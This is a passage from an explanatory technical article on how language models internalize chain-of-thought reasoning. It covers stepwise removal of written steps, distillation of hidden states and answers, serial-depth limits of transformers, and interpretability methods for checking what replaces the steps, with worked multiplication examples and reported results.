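# What Language Models Compute in Place of Written Steps When Chain-of-Thought Is Internalized

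## Written steps, hidden states and the tools for looking inside a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. When asked to multiply two numbers, it can give the answer at once or write out intermediate results first. Researchers call these written steps a chain-of-thought (CoT). The steps usually make answers in arithmetic and logic more accurate, but they always take extra time. Since 2023, several groups have tried to keep the accuracy without the written steps. They train a model on worked solutions, then remove the steps as training continues until the model answers directly. When this works, something inside the network replaces the written steps, but researchers only partly understand what it is.

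### One sum, three ways of training

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, use 12 × 34 as their example. Long multiplication splits it into 12 × 4 + 12 × 30, that is 48 + 360, which makes 408. (Their models handle every number with its lowest digit first, because that order makes prediction easier.)

A model with explicit CoT learns from examples that contain the question, the steps and the answer. When asked for 12 × 34, it writes 48 + 360 before 408. Direct training, also called "No CoT" or standard fine-tuning, uses examples with only the question and the answer. In implicit CoT training, the examples include the steps at first, but the trainers delete them a few tokens at a time, and the finished model goes straight from 12 × 34 to 408. An implicit model and a directly trained one therefore have the same input, output and speed in use. They differ only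 in their training history and, as a result, in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Written steps serve two purposes, and Deng and colleagues build their method on the distinction. During training, the steps provide supervision by setting a target for every intermediate quantity as well as the final digits. During use, they act as a scratchpad that holds results for later computation. Explicit CoT has both, direct training has neither, and implicit CoT has the supervision without the scratchpad. If an implicit model succeeds where a directly trained model of the same size fails, the missing scratchpad cannot explain the failure, since neither model had one.

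*Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses "implicit" more broadly, for any multi-step inference whose intermediate states stay hidden, including in systems that feed vectors back into themselves or run the same layers repeatedly. Implicit CoT in the narrower sense uses an ordinary network with no added mechanisms.

### Inside a transformer

The network is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words, parts of words or, in arithmetic experiments, single digits), and each token occupies one position. The network turns each token into a vector, adds information about its position, and passes the row of vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

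A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions. For a given position, a head computes a score for each position available to it, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights. The second part, the MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), transforms each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to what was there before. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and with some normalisation left out,

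hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ), where h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁).

Because layers add and do not replace, a result from layer 3 can still be there in layer 9.

Text-generating transformers also use a masking rule, under which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) states this rule formally. Within one run through the layers, called a forward pass, information therefore moves only forward along the text and up through the layers. At the top layer, the last position's hidden state yields a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

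A model that answers directly still writes 408 one digit at a time, in three passes, and each digit becomes input for the next. The internalized computation can therefore use the positions of the answer itself.

### Why a single pass has a fixed length

Many operations within a layer run in parallel, but each layer needs the output of the one below. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this serial depth as the length of the longest chain of elementary operations in which each needs the result of the previous one. Adding n numbers, for example, takes about log₂ n rounds, because one can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, until one number is left. For Google's Gemma 3 models at full text length, they obtain upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662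 for the 27-billion-parameter version, so the bound grows only 2.6 times while the parameter count grows 27 times.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule of thumb for a standard transformer with L layers, hidden states of d numbers and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

With 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and 1,024 tokens, the total is 12 × (40 + 10 + 17) = 804. Doubling the length of the text adds 12 to the total, and doubling the number of layers doubles it. The total counts operations such as additions and multiplications, which don't convert into steps of reasoning at a fixed rate.

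A written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom one. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a transformer has no other route from later layers to earlier ones. A model that writes T tokens can therefore chain T passes together. Internalization removes the written steps and, with them, this chaining. Sheffield and colleagues discuss the training method of Deng and colleagues and observe that folding several steps into one pass does not make the pass any deeper. The internalized model therefore has to do its computation within the layers it already had.

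Complexity theory makes the limit precise, at least for inputs that grow without bound. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that essentially all known results place transformers without CoT within TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve. Such transformers cannot in general decide whether two nodes in a graph are connected, according to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). Written steps lift this restriction, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that T steps are enough to solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve.

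None of this rules out internalizing a task of fixed size, such as multiplying two four-digit numbers. Multiplication is a promising case because circuits of only logarithmic depth can compute it. A long procedure is much less promising if each step cannot be computed without the result of the one before.

### What counts as internalization

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, offer a definition. Write G(θ, x) for the next token that a model with weights θ produces after the text x. Let the model append that token to x and continue, and write G_T(θ, x) for the token it produces at the T-th round, ignoring those in between. New weights θ′ internalize this procedure if

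G(θ′, x) = G_T(θ, x) for every input x,

and if the new computation takes less time on every input. The second condition holds more or less automatically for T greater than one, since one pass replaces T passes over an ever longer text. In words, the new weights give in one pass the very answer that the old weights gave after T generated tokens.

"Every input" is a severe demand, and the same authors add a weaker version that fits practice better. It fixes a distribution D of questions x with correct answers y, a measure of loss, and a tolerance ε, and requires only

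| E[loss(G(θ′, x), y)] − E[loss(G_T(θ, x), y)] | ≤ ε,

where E is the average over D. This compares average losses and not individual answers. Two models that each get 5% of the questions wrong, but different questions, satisfy it with no tolerance at all. It also places no constraint on inputs that D leaves out, and the gap is a real one: in their own experiments on automata, Tsilivis and colleagues find that internalized models lose accuracy on inputs drawn in a different way.

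Both versions cover answers and running time but not how the new weights produce the answer, so a model can meet the definition in quite different ways.

### What might replace the steps

A model that answers 12 × 34 with only "408" may still carry out the steps it used to write, in the same order, across its layers. An early layer might compute 48, a later one 360, and a still later one their sum. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence for this kind of staged computation in factual questions that need two lookups, where early layers identify the linking entity and later layers use it. If the model works this way, the number of layers limits the number of steps, and intermediate results should become readable in order from the first layer to the last.

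A model may also store intermediate results at other token positions. An attention head can combine two digits at one position and leave the result in the hidden state there, for a head in a higher layer to read later. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of storage in a model that multiplies four-digit numbers with only two layers, which leaves little room for a long sequence of steps computed one layer after another.

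Alternatively, the model may have replaced the written method with a different, parallel algorithm. For example, one can work out 12 × 34 by columns. The units are 2 × 4 = 8. The tens are 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the digit is 0 and 1 carries over. The hundreds are 1 × 3 plus the carry, which is 4. The result is 408, and the written method's intermediate results, 48 and 360, never appear. The four small products do not depend on one another, so a network can compute them all at once. If a model works like this, a search for the written intermediate results may find nothing even though the computation is sound.

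The remaining candidate is a shortcut, a rule that gives correct answers on familiar inputs without performing the computation. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which models doing arithmetic without written steps treated operations as if their order did not matter. The models did well on problems that followed a fixed template, but their performance collapsed when the premises came in random order.

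These accounts can overlap. For example, a parallel algorithm has to store its results somewhere, and other token positions are an obvious place. A model might also compute two steps in successive layers and guess the third.

### Looking inside

Input perturbation changes a model's input and measures the effect on its output, without directly altering its hidden states. Bai and colleagues swap one digit of one factor at random and record how far the logits of each output digit move, using 1,000 samples for each pairing of input and output digit. The units digit of a factor can affect every digit of the product, while its hundreds digit cannot affect the product's units or tens. If an output digit's logits don't move when an input digit it depends on changes, the model is not computing the product. Logits that move wherever they should are weaker evidence, because they show that information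 from the input reaches the output but not how it gets there.

A linear probe tests whether a hidden state contains a particular quantity. Researchers collect hidden states h from many inputs and fit a vector w so that w · h approximates the quantity's true value for each input. Success on new inputs shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not whether the model uses it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two safeguards from earlier work. Because a probe can score well by memorising individual words, researchers compare it with a second probe trained on random labels. To test whether the model uses the information, they remove the direction the probe found and measure how much the model's performance drops. In arithmetic, a quantity like 12 × 4 also correlates with its own digits, so a probe can reach a middling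 score from the digits alone.

Probing also tests only for properties that researchers have chosen beforehand, one of several caveats that *Beyond Decodability* (2026) lists. If a model multiplies by columns, for example, a failed probe for 48 doesn't show what the model computes instead.

An attention map shows a head's weights, and so which positions it takes its vectors from. A head that divides its weight between the 2 of 12 and the 4 of 34 may be helping to compute 2 × 4, but the map does not show what the vectors contained or whether any later layer used the result. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often failed to correlate with other measures of an input's importance, and that very different weights could yield equivalent predictions. Researchers still publish attention maps, though *Mechanistic?* (2024) notes that they now support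 them with causal tests more often.

The usual causal test is activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observes the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). For example, one might run the model on 12 × 34 but replace the hidden state at a single position and layer with the corresponding one from a run on 12 × 35. If the answer changes from 408 to 420, that state causally influences the answer. But this does not show that the original state contained the product 12 × 4, because it may have contained only the digit 4, which the model multiplies by 12 later.

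*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists such correlated variables among the method's main risks. Other main risks include patched states that do not fit their new context and duplicate circuits that can hide the importance of the circuit being tested. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that patching only part of a hidden state can change the output through a direction that plays no part in the model's normal computation.

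An effect measured at one site may not persist when something else in the network changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) prove in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one site at a time can miss interactions between sites. For idealised linear connections and a fairly simple class of candidate mechanisms, this method misses 30.0% of the dimensions of that class with two sites and 71.4% with five. The problem may be smaller in practice. On one well-studied connection in GPT-2 small, altering an earlier head changed a later head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size.

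Evidence is stronger when several interventions agree. The standard in *From Approximation to Emergence* is that patching should restore a behaviour, removing the proposed circuit should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to held-out examples. For internalized reasoning, some held-out examples should come from a different distribution than the training data, because a shortcut can pass all the other tests.

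## Removing the written steps a few tokens at a time

Deng and colleagues' training method, stepwise internalization, needs only one model, whereas their earlier method distilled the hidden states of one model into another. The new method deletes tokens from the start of the written steps, moving towards the answer, and trains the model for a while after each deletion.

### The loss and the schedule

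Let x be the question, y the answer and z₁, …, zₘ the m tokens of the written steps. At the start, training minimises the usual loss for explicit CoT,

−log P_θ(y, z₁, …, zₘ | x),

where P_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to the steps and the answer. By training update t, the schedule has removed the first s(t) tokens, and the loss becomes

−log P_θ(y, zₖ₊₁, …, zₘ | x), with k = min(s(t), m).

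This loss is a sum with one term per token, each conditioned on the question and the remaining tokens before it. Deleting a token removes its term and also prevents the model from using that token to predict the ones after it.

The schedule is linear:

s(t) = ⌊Δ · t / T⌋.

Here T is the number of updates in an epoch (one pass through the training data), and Δ is the number of tokens to delete per epoch. The main experiments use Δ = 8. With 808,000 training problems and batches of 32, an epoch has 25,250 updates, so training removes one token about every 3,160 updates. The initial phase with complete steps can be very short. The training command for nine-digit numbers in the paper's code repository, *Internalize CoT Step by Step*, sets the number of preliminary epochs to zero, so the first deletion comes after an eighth of an epoch.

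The length of training depends on how much text there is to delete. In the repository's example, 3719 × 3349, the written solution lists four partial products (33471, 148760, 1115700 and 11157000), with a subtotal after the second (182231) and third (1297931). With plus signs and brackets, that makes 46 tokens. In this format, multiplying two N-digit numbers takes 3N² + N − 6 tokens, which gives 74 for five digits, 148 for seven and 246 for nine. Deng and colleagues describe this growth as exponential in their list of limitations, but the token counts they report are quadratic. At eight tokens per epoch, removing all of them takes about 6 epochs for four-digit numbers and 31 for nine-digit ones.

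### 12 × 34, stage by stage

The paper's small example takes six deletions. With the lowest digit first, the question is 2 1 × 4 3, the steps are 8 4 + 0 6 3 (for 48 + 360), and the answer is 8 0 4.

| Stage | Steps still written | What the text no longer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | nothing |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 2 × 4 = 8, the units digit of the answer |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 1 × 4 = 4, one part of the tens column |
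| 3 | 0 6 3 | a plus sign, which holds no number |
| 4 | 6 3 | the final 0 of 360, which is there in every problem |
| 5 | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6, the other part of the tens column |
| 6 | none | 1 × 3 = 3, which joins the carry in the hundreds column |

Some deletions are much harder for the model than others. Losing the plus sign should make almost no difference. After the fifth deletion, the model has to produce the tens digit of the answer from 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 with neither product written out, and it also needs the carry for the next digit.

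The model already has to compute the small products at stage 0, such as 2 × 4 to write the 8. It can then attend to that 8 when it produces the answer, but once the 8 is deleted, it must either keep the result in a hidden state or compute it again. For the tens digit, the model at stage 0 only has to add a written 4 and a written 6, but at stage 5 it must do both multiplications and the addition in the remaining passes. The table lists what the arithmetic requires, and a network could meet the requirement in some other way.

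Tsilivis and colleagues study a simplified case, parity, in which each deletion adds exactly one bit to what the model must compute without writing. The task is to decide whether an odd number of ones occurs among certain bits of the input, and the model has to discover which bits count. The written steps give the parity of the first relevant bit, then of the first two, and so on. Suppose the model can already compute the parity of the first three directly from the input. When that token is removed, the first remaining token is the parity of the first four, so the model only has to find and include one more bit. Removing all the steps at once would require it to find the whole set together, which is the computationally hard version of the task.

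The remaining steps may help for a second reason, which is easier to see in the longer multiplication. When the row 33471 and most of the row 148760 are gone, the loss still contains a term for every digit of the subtotal 182231. To predict those digits, the model must add two rows that it can no longer read in full, so it gets a training signal about a hidden intermediate result. The paper has no experiment that isolates this effect.

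### Two measures against instability

Each deletion changes the loss abruptly, and Deng and colleagues found in their first experiments that training often became unstable. They traced the instability to two causes and used a different remedy for each.

One cause is the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps a running average of squared gradients for each weight and divides each update by the square root of that average. Late in a stage, the loss is low and both the gradients and the average are small. Deleting tokens makes the gradients jump, but the average takes time to catch up, so the next updates can be several times too large. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimizer's state whenever they remove another token. Tsilivis and colleagues do the same at each stage of their experiments and also shorten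 AdamW's averaging window so that it adapts faster.

The other cause would remain even with a perfect optimizer. A model that fits the data with s tokens missing has had no practice with s + 1 missing. The remedy, removal smoothing, adds a random offset o to the schedule:

s*(t) = s(t) + o, with P(o) ∝ e^(−λo) for o = 0, 1, 2, …

Summing the series gives P(o = 0) = 1 − e^(−λ). At λ = 4, the value used in all the experiments, the offset is zero in 98.2% of cases and at least one in the remaining 1.8%. Training covers about 101,000 problems between one deletion and the next, so even 1.8% means that about 1,850 of them already have the next token missing.

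### What the method achieved

Deng and colleagues mainly used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers. They trained a separate model for each number length and tested each on 1,000 problems, counting an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Task | Tokens of written steps | Direct training | Stepwise internalization | Explicit CoT | Speed gain over explicit CoT |
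|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 digits | 46 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6 times |
| 5 × 5 digits | 74 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 7 times |
| 7 × 7 digits | 148 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 8 times |
| 9 × 9 digits | 246 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 11 times |

The contrast with direct training is the most important result, since neither finished model writes out intermediate steps. The older distillation method fell in between, scoring 0.97 on four digits and 0.10 on five. In the nine-digit case, the model has only twelve layers to replace 246 written tokens, so it cannot use one layer per token. It must do much of the work in parallel or spread it over the forward passes that produce the answer.

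Nine-digit multiplication was surprisingly easier than five-digit, but the difference probably reflects luck in training more than anything about multiplication, since the five-digit model in the code repository scores 1.00 rather than 0.95. An appendix to the paper reports two nine-digit runs that both used the standard Δ = 8 and differed only in their random seed. One solved the task, and the other failed once all the steps were removed.

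A network of this size can learn to multiply long numbers without written steps, despite the zeros for direct training. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits from a mixture of shorter and longer problems, using a method specific to arithmetic. MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model that also trained on mixed lengths, reached 0.90 on five digits. The written steps let the network find a solution when it trained on problems of a single length.

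The gains were smaller on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, for these problems.

| Model | Direct training | Stepwise internalization | Explicit CoT | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 7% |
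| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 43% |

Mistral's 0.51 was the best published result in 2024 for a model that wrote no steps. GPT-4 scored 0.44 when asked for the answer alone, but it had only five examples in its prompt, while Mistral had trained on 378,000 problems. Phi-3 hardly benefited from the method, although it scored highest of the four models with its steps written out. The length of the steps can't be the obstacle, because the median solution in the test set has 24 tokens, about a tenth of the number for nine-digit multiplication. Word problems differ from multiplication because each needs its own sequence of operations, so the model cannot use a single fixed procedure.

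### Where only part of the steps would go

The method reached its limit at eleven digits, where GPT-2 Small's accuracy fell to zero by the time all the steps had been removed. But every stage of training yields a usable model. With only some of the steps removed, the model solved more than 70% of the problems at four times the speed of explicit CoT. The checkpoint in the repository has an accuracy of 74%.

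Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to limited model capacity. They also tried laying out the steps as a binary tree, in which the model adds rows in pairs and then adds the results in pairs. This layout reached 0.95 on nine digits but also failed on eleven, so the problem is not specific to one way of writing the solution. The cause may instead be how training proceeded, since a network of the same size learned 14-digit multiplication by other means, and a nine-digit run can fail with an unlucky seed.

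Newer models trained differently show a similar limit. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) train Qwen3 models to respond as if they had already written the first part of their reasoning. One task is graph colouring, which means giving each node of a network a colour so that no two connected nodes match. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 92% of these problems with its full reasoning. Versions trained to absorb between 30% and 70% of the reasoning scored 4 to 5 points higher and wrote a half to two thirds as much text. The version trained to absorb all of it scored 12%, below the original model's 29% with reasoning mode off. Kalwar and colleagues fix the share of reasoning to absorb at the start and do not compare their method with gradual deletion, so a slower approach might have let the model absorb more.

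### What happened without each ingredient

Deng and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time on seven-digit multiplication, where the schedule has 148 tokens to delete. Even with the full method, validation accuracy dropped to zero at one point before recovering. The altered versions had similar collapses and never fully recovered.

Without removal smoothing, accuracy fell to zero after about 50 deletions, a third of the way through, and stayed low. Without the optimizer reset, it collapsed after about 100. Deleting 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8 kept training from converging, and deleting from the end of the steps instead of the beginning gave much worse accuracy than the full method. The published figure has one curve for each version, and identical nine-digit runs could succeed or fail, so a single collapse is weak evidence about any one ingredient.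 Still, all four changes made results worse, which is some evidence that the full method's choices help.

The finding about the direction of deletion has the best independent support. Tsilivis and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to add up a sequence of numbers modulo 3, 5 or 7, with the running totals as the written steps. About a third of the runs succeeded when they deleted the steps from the left, and none succeeded when they deleted them from the right.

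The two groups explain this differently. Deng and colleagues attribute it to the number of positions available for hidden computation. The last steps depend on the earlier ones, so a model that loses its last steps first must do the missing work in the few positions between the remaining steps and the answer. If the first steps are removed first, the work can spread over all the positions of the question. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute it to the way the network marks positions. Their transformers label each position with a fixed number, and the same MLP block processes every position, so it must use the label to select between a simple one-step addition and the growing hidden one. Deletion from the left keeps the hidden addition right after the question, whereas deletion from the right moves it at every stage, so the MLP has to keep relearning where to perform it.

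One could distinguish between the two accounts by deleting from the right in a network that does not number its positions in this way. The handicap should shrink if the labels cause it and remain if the lack of room does. Deng and colleagues tried keeping the original position numbers after each deletion, so that the rest of the solution did not shift. Training became more stable, but final accuracy was about the same. They do not report combining this with deletion from the right, where the explanation of Tsilivis and colleagues predicts the largest effect.

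### Other orders and speeds of removal

Tsilivis and colleagues also tested a third order, which they call inductive. At stage t it keeps only every t-th step. For a sum of 25 numbers, stage 5 leaves the running totals after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 numbers, so the model learns to do five additions at a time. All the jumps grow together, whereas deletion from the left creates a single growing jump and leaves the other steps at their original size. In one-layer networks, the inductive order succeeded consistently more often than deletion from the left. Other schedules are more radical. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removes half of the remaining steps at each stage, and Tsilivis and colleagues also train on solutions of all lengths mixed together.

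The speed of removal has received less systematic study. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* compares only 8 and 16 tokens per epoch, and suggests that an adaptive schedule, which removes more tokens only once the loss is low enough, might be faster and safer. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) removes tokens much more slowly, with 16 epochs of training for every 8 tokens removed in the later stages, but still follows a fixed schedule.

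An experiment on a related method, Coconut, suggests that training is faster and more accurate when each stage begins only after the model has learned the previous one. Coconut also removes written steps in stages, but it replaces them with vectors that the model computes and feeds back to itself. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) used Coconut to train a model to decide which of two nodes in a graph can be reached from a given start. With a fixed 25 epochs per stage, the model took 468 epochs to reach 95% accuracy. Its accuracy climbed to 68.1% by stage 7, then fell back to chance level by stage 11 before recovering. When the next stage began only after the model had passed 90% on the current one in five consecutive checks, it reached 95% in 132 epochs, and final accuracy rose from 97.6% to 99.9%. Stepwise internalization gives up the extra passes through the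 network that Coconut keeps, so the size of its gain may differ.

Training can still stall if the difficulty rises too much at once, even when the model must reach high accuracy before each increase. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B to name the next move in a proof, with no written steps at any stage. They gradually increase how many moves ahead the model must search, each time waiting until it reaches 98% accuracy. The model reached a depth of 256 moves when the

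depth increased by 8 at a time, but stalled at 128 when it increased by 64.

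## Distilling a reasoning model into one that answers directly

Stepwise internalization removes the written steps without specifying what the hidden computation should look like. Distillation, the older method, trains a student that answers directly to copy a teacher that writes out its steps. The student may copy the teacher's hidden states or only its final answers, and the results differ widely.

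### Copying the teacher's hidden states

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) introduced implicit CoT with three networks, called the teacher, the student and the emulator. The teacher is first trained to write out its reasoning steps. As it writes T tokens of steps, each of its L layers produces one hidden state per token, giving an L × T grid of vectors. The student receives only L of these vectors, one for each of its own layers.

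The selection runs diagonally through the grid. From layer l, it takes the hidden state at token

t_l = min(⌊1 + Δ(l − 1)⌋, T),

where Δ sets the spacing. For multiplication the best choice was Δ = (T − 1)/(L − 1), which spreads the selection over the whole solution. The steps for two four-digit numbers take 47 tokens, counting an end marker, and GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so Δ is about 4.2. The method therefore takes layer 1 at token 1, layer 2 at token 5, layer 3 at token 9, and so on up to layer 12 at token 47. The first of these vectors is easy to predict from the question, because the first token is always the same separator. By the last one, the teacher has written all its steps and is ready to answer.

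Taking the teacher's states along the diagonal gave a validation accuracy of 100.0% on four-digit multiplication, whereas taking them from a single layer gave 84.4% or 57.6%, depending on the layer. Taking them from every layer at the first token gave 29.9%, about the same as direct training, which makes sense because the teacher has not yet computed anything at that point.

In the first of three training stages, the student learns to answer from the teacher's states. At the position right after the question, the selected vectors pass through a small trainable network and replace the student's own hidden states, layer by layer. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and the student trains only on the answer. The student isn't useful by itself after this stage, because the teacher would still have to write the steps.

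The second stage removes that dependence. The emulator, a network with as many layers as the teacher, reads only the question and learns to predict the selected vectors, one per layer. It minimises

Σₗ ‖zₗ − ẑₗ‖²,

where zₗ is the teacher's vector and ẑₗ the prediction. The teacher produced these vectors over dozens of successive passes, but the emulator has to produce them on one way up through its layers.

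In the third stage, the emulator's predictions go into the student, and the combined system trains end to end on questions and answers. This stage needs no written steps, and its loss no longer ties the predicted vectors to the teacher's. The finished system runs at 66% to 73% of the speed of a directly trained model because the emulator adds computation.

### When several solutions are correct

Unlike multiplication in a fixed format, a word problem can be solved with steps written in more than one order. If someone owns 30 history books and 25 literature books, a solution may say 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, and the teacher's hidden states differ between the two. The emulator receives only the question, which doesn't indicate the order. Training with squared error therefore moves its prediction towards the average of the two vectors, which may not correspond to any solution.

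Deng and colleagues therefore let the emulator predict a mixture. At each layer it gives probabilities to a set of components, and each component c has its own vector f(hₗ, c), where hₗ is the emulator's hidden state. When they trained this mixture directly, it tended to use only a few components. So they tied every component to a word: the right component at layer l is the token w_l that stands at position t_l in the written solution. The loss becomes

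Σₗ [ ½‖zₗ − f(hₗ, wₗ)‖² − log P(cₗ = wₗ) ].

In the book problem, one order trains the component "30" and the other trains "25", so the two vectors are no longer blended. The joined system stays differentiable because it uses a sharpened softmax, which puts nearly all the weight on the most probable component. On GSM8K, the mixture raised GPT-2 Small's validation accuracy from 11.2% to 20.2%.

Since the components are words, one can also read them as a trace. Before the joint training, the trace for one problem was "10*2=20 10+20=30", which matched the steps in the data exactly. Afterwards the traces were strings of unrelated word fragments, although GPT-2 Medium's accuracy had risen from about 10% to 21.9%. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the internal reasoning may have moved away from the human method. That is possible, but the traces are poor evidence for it. The joint training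 loss has no term that keeps the component "30" linked to the number 30, so the words could stop matching the numbers while the vectors still held the same quantities. The fragments were also nearly identical from one problem to the next, so the choice of component probably no longer carried much information about the problem.

### Why the method falls behind gradual deletion

| Model and task | Direct training | Distilled hidden states | Explicit CoT |
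|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 4 × 4 digits | 0.29 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 Small, 5 × 5 digits | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 Medium, 5 × 5 digits | 0.02 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 Small, GSM8K | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 Medium, GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

To explain the gap to explicit CoT, Deng and colleagues suggest that the networks may have too few layers for the number of steps, and that their pretraining had prepared them for reasoning in text. The five-digit results fit the first suggestion. With 75 tokens of steps, the diagonal samples about one token in seven for GPT-2 Small's 12 layers and one in three for GPT-2 Medium's 24. The smaller model had managed four digits with one token in four. (GPT-2 Medium is also wider, so depth may not deserve all the credit.)

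But twelve layers are enough for the task, since GPT-2 Small later learned it by stepwise internalization. They may be too few only for this method, which samples one moment of the solution for each layer.

No experiment has isolated the cause, but the designs differ in two ways that plausibly matter. First, the emulator has to match vectors that the teacher formed with its steps written out, and squared error penalises every mismatch, including those with no bearing on the answer. Gradual deletion sets no such targets. Second, the emulator must learn the whole solution at once, whereas gradual deletion trains the model to do the steps internally a little at a time. The third stage loosens the matching requirement by training the emulator and student together, which helped. When Deng and colleagues kept the emulator fixed and trained only the student, GPT-2 Medium reached 13.0% on GSM8K instead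 of 21.9%. However, joint training still starts from the emulator that was trained to match the teacher's vectors.

### Copying only the answers

A much simpler method is to have a model reason in writing, discard the reasoning, and train the same model to give the answer directly. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama-2-70B-chat in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, whose title uses psychology's terms for deliberate and automatic thinking. The written steps serve only to improve the answers used for training. The model isn't trained on the steps themselves, so this is direct training on labels that the model produced.

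The method uses questions without known answers, so it cannot find bad labels by checking them against correct ones. It can filter them in two ways. One filter samples several answers to each question and keeps the majority answer, or drops the question if no answer has a majority. The other changes the question in a way that should not affect the answer, and drops the question if the model's answer changes. Both filters test only for consistency, so they can keep wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

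Yu and colleagues distilled four procedures. In Rephrase and Respond, the model restates a question before answering it. In System 2 Attention, it rewrites the question to remove irrelevant or biased material. In Branch-Solve-Merge, which is used to judge which of two responses is better, the model lists criteria, scores the responses on each, and combines the scores. The fourth procedure is ordinary CoT.

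| Procedure | Task | Without the procedure | With it | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond | joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrase and Respond | tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| System 2 Attention | trivia questions with a biased opinion added | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | judging responses (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
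| CoT | GSM8K | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The first three procedures distilled well, and the student beat its teacher in three of their four tests. Distilling Branch-Solve-Merge cut the number of generated tokens from about 2,118 to 4. For this procedure, the filter kept a verdict only if the same response won in both orders of presentation. The student trained on these verdicts changed its verdict with the order in 12.2% of cases, compared with 30.4% for the full procedure.

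Not all of these gains come from internalized reasoning. On the last-letter task, Yu and colleagues also trained the model on its own direct answers after filtering them. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 69.5% without any reasoning procedure, so more than half of the improvement could come from practice on the task. Filtering accounts for another part, since training on unfiltered answers from Rephrase and Respond gave 87.5% accuracy. On the coin-flip task, the student still wrote 50 tokens per answer on average, so it may have written out some of its reasoning.

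Distilling CoT into direct answers failed completely on GSM8K. The training set held 7,461 questions, each with the majority answer from ten written solutions, and the student did no better than the original model with eight solved examples in its prompt. Yu and colleagues conclude that math problems need a very different kind of reasoning from the other tasks. They may be right, but the training set was also small, and 43% of its answers were wrong. GPT-2 Small, which is hundreds of times smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model used here, reached 0.13 by direct training on 378,000 problems. The failure is thus little evidence of what the larger model could compute in a single pass. It does show that a small set of noisy answers can't replace supervision on the steps.

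### A few vectors in place of the words

A third kind of distillation removes the written steps but keeps the extra forward passes. In *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the model reads the question and then produces six vectors before it answers. Each vector is the top layer's hidden state, passed through a small network and fed back in as the next input. Coconut uses a similar loop.

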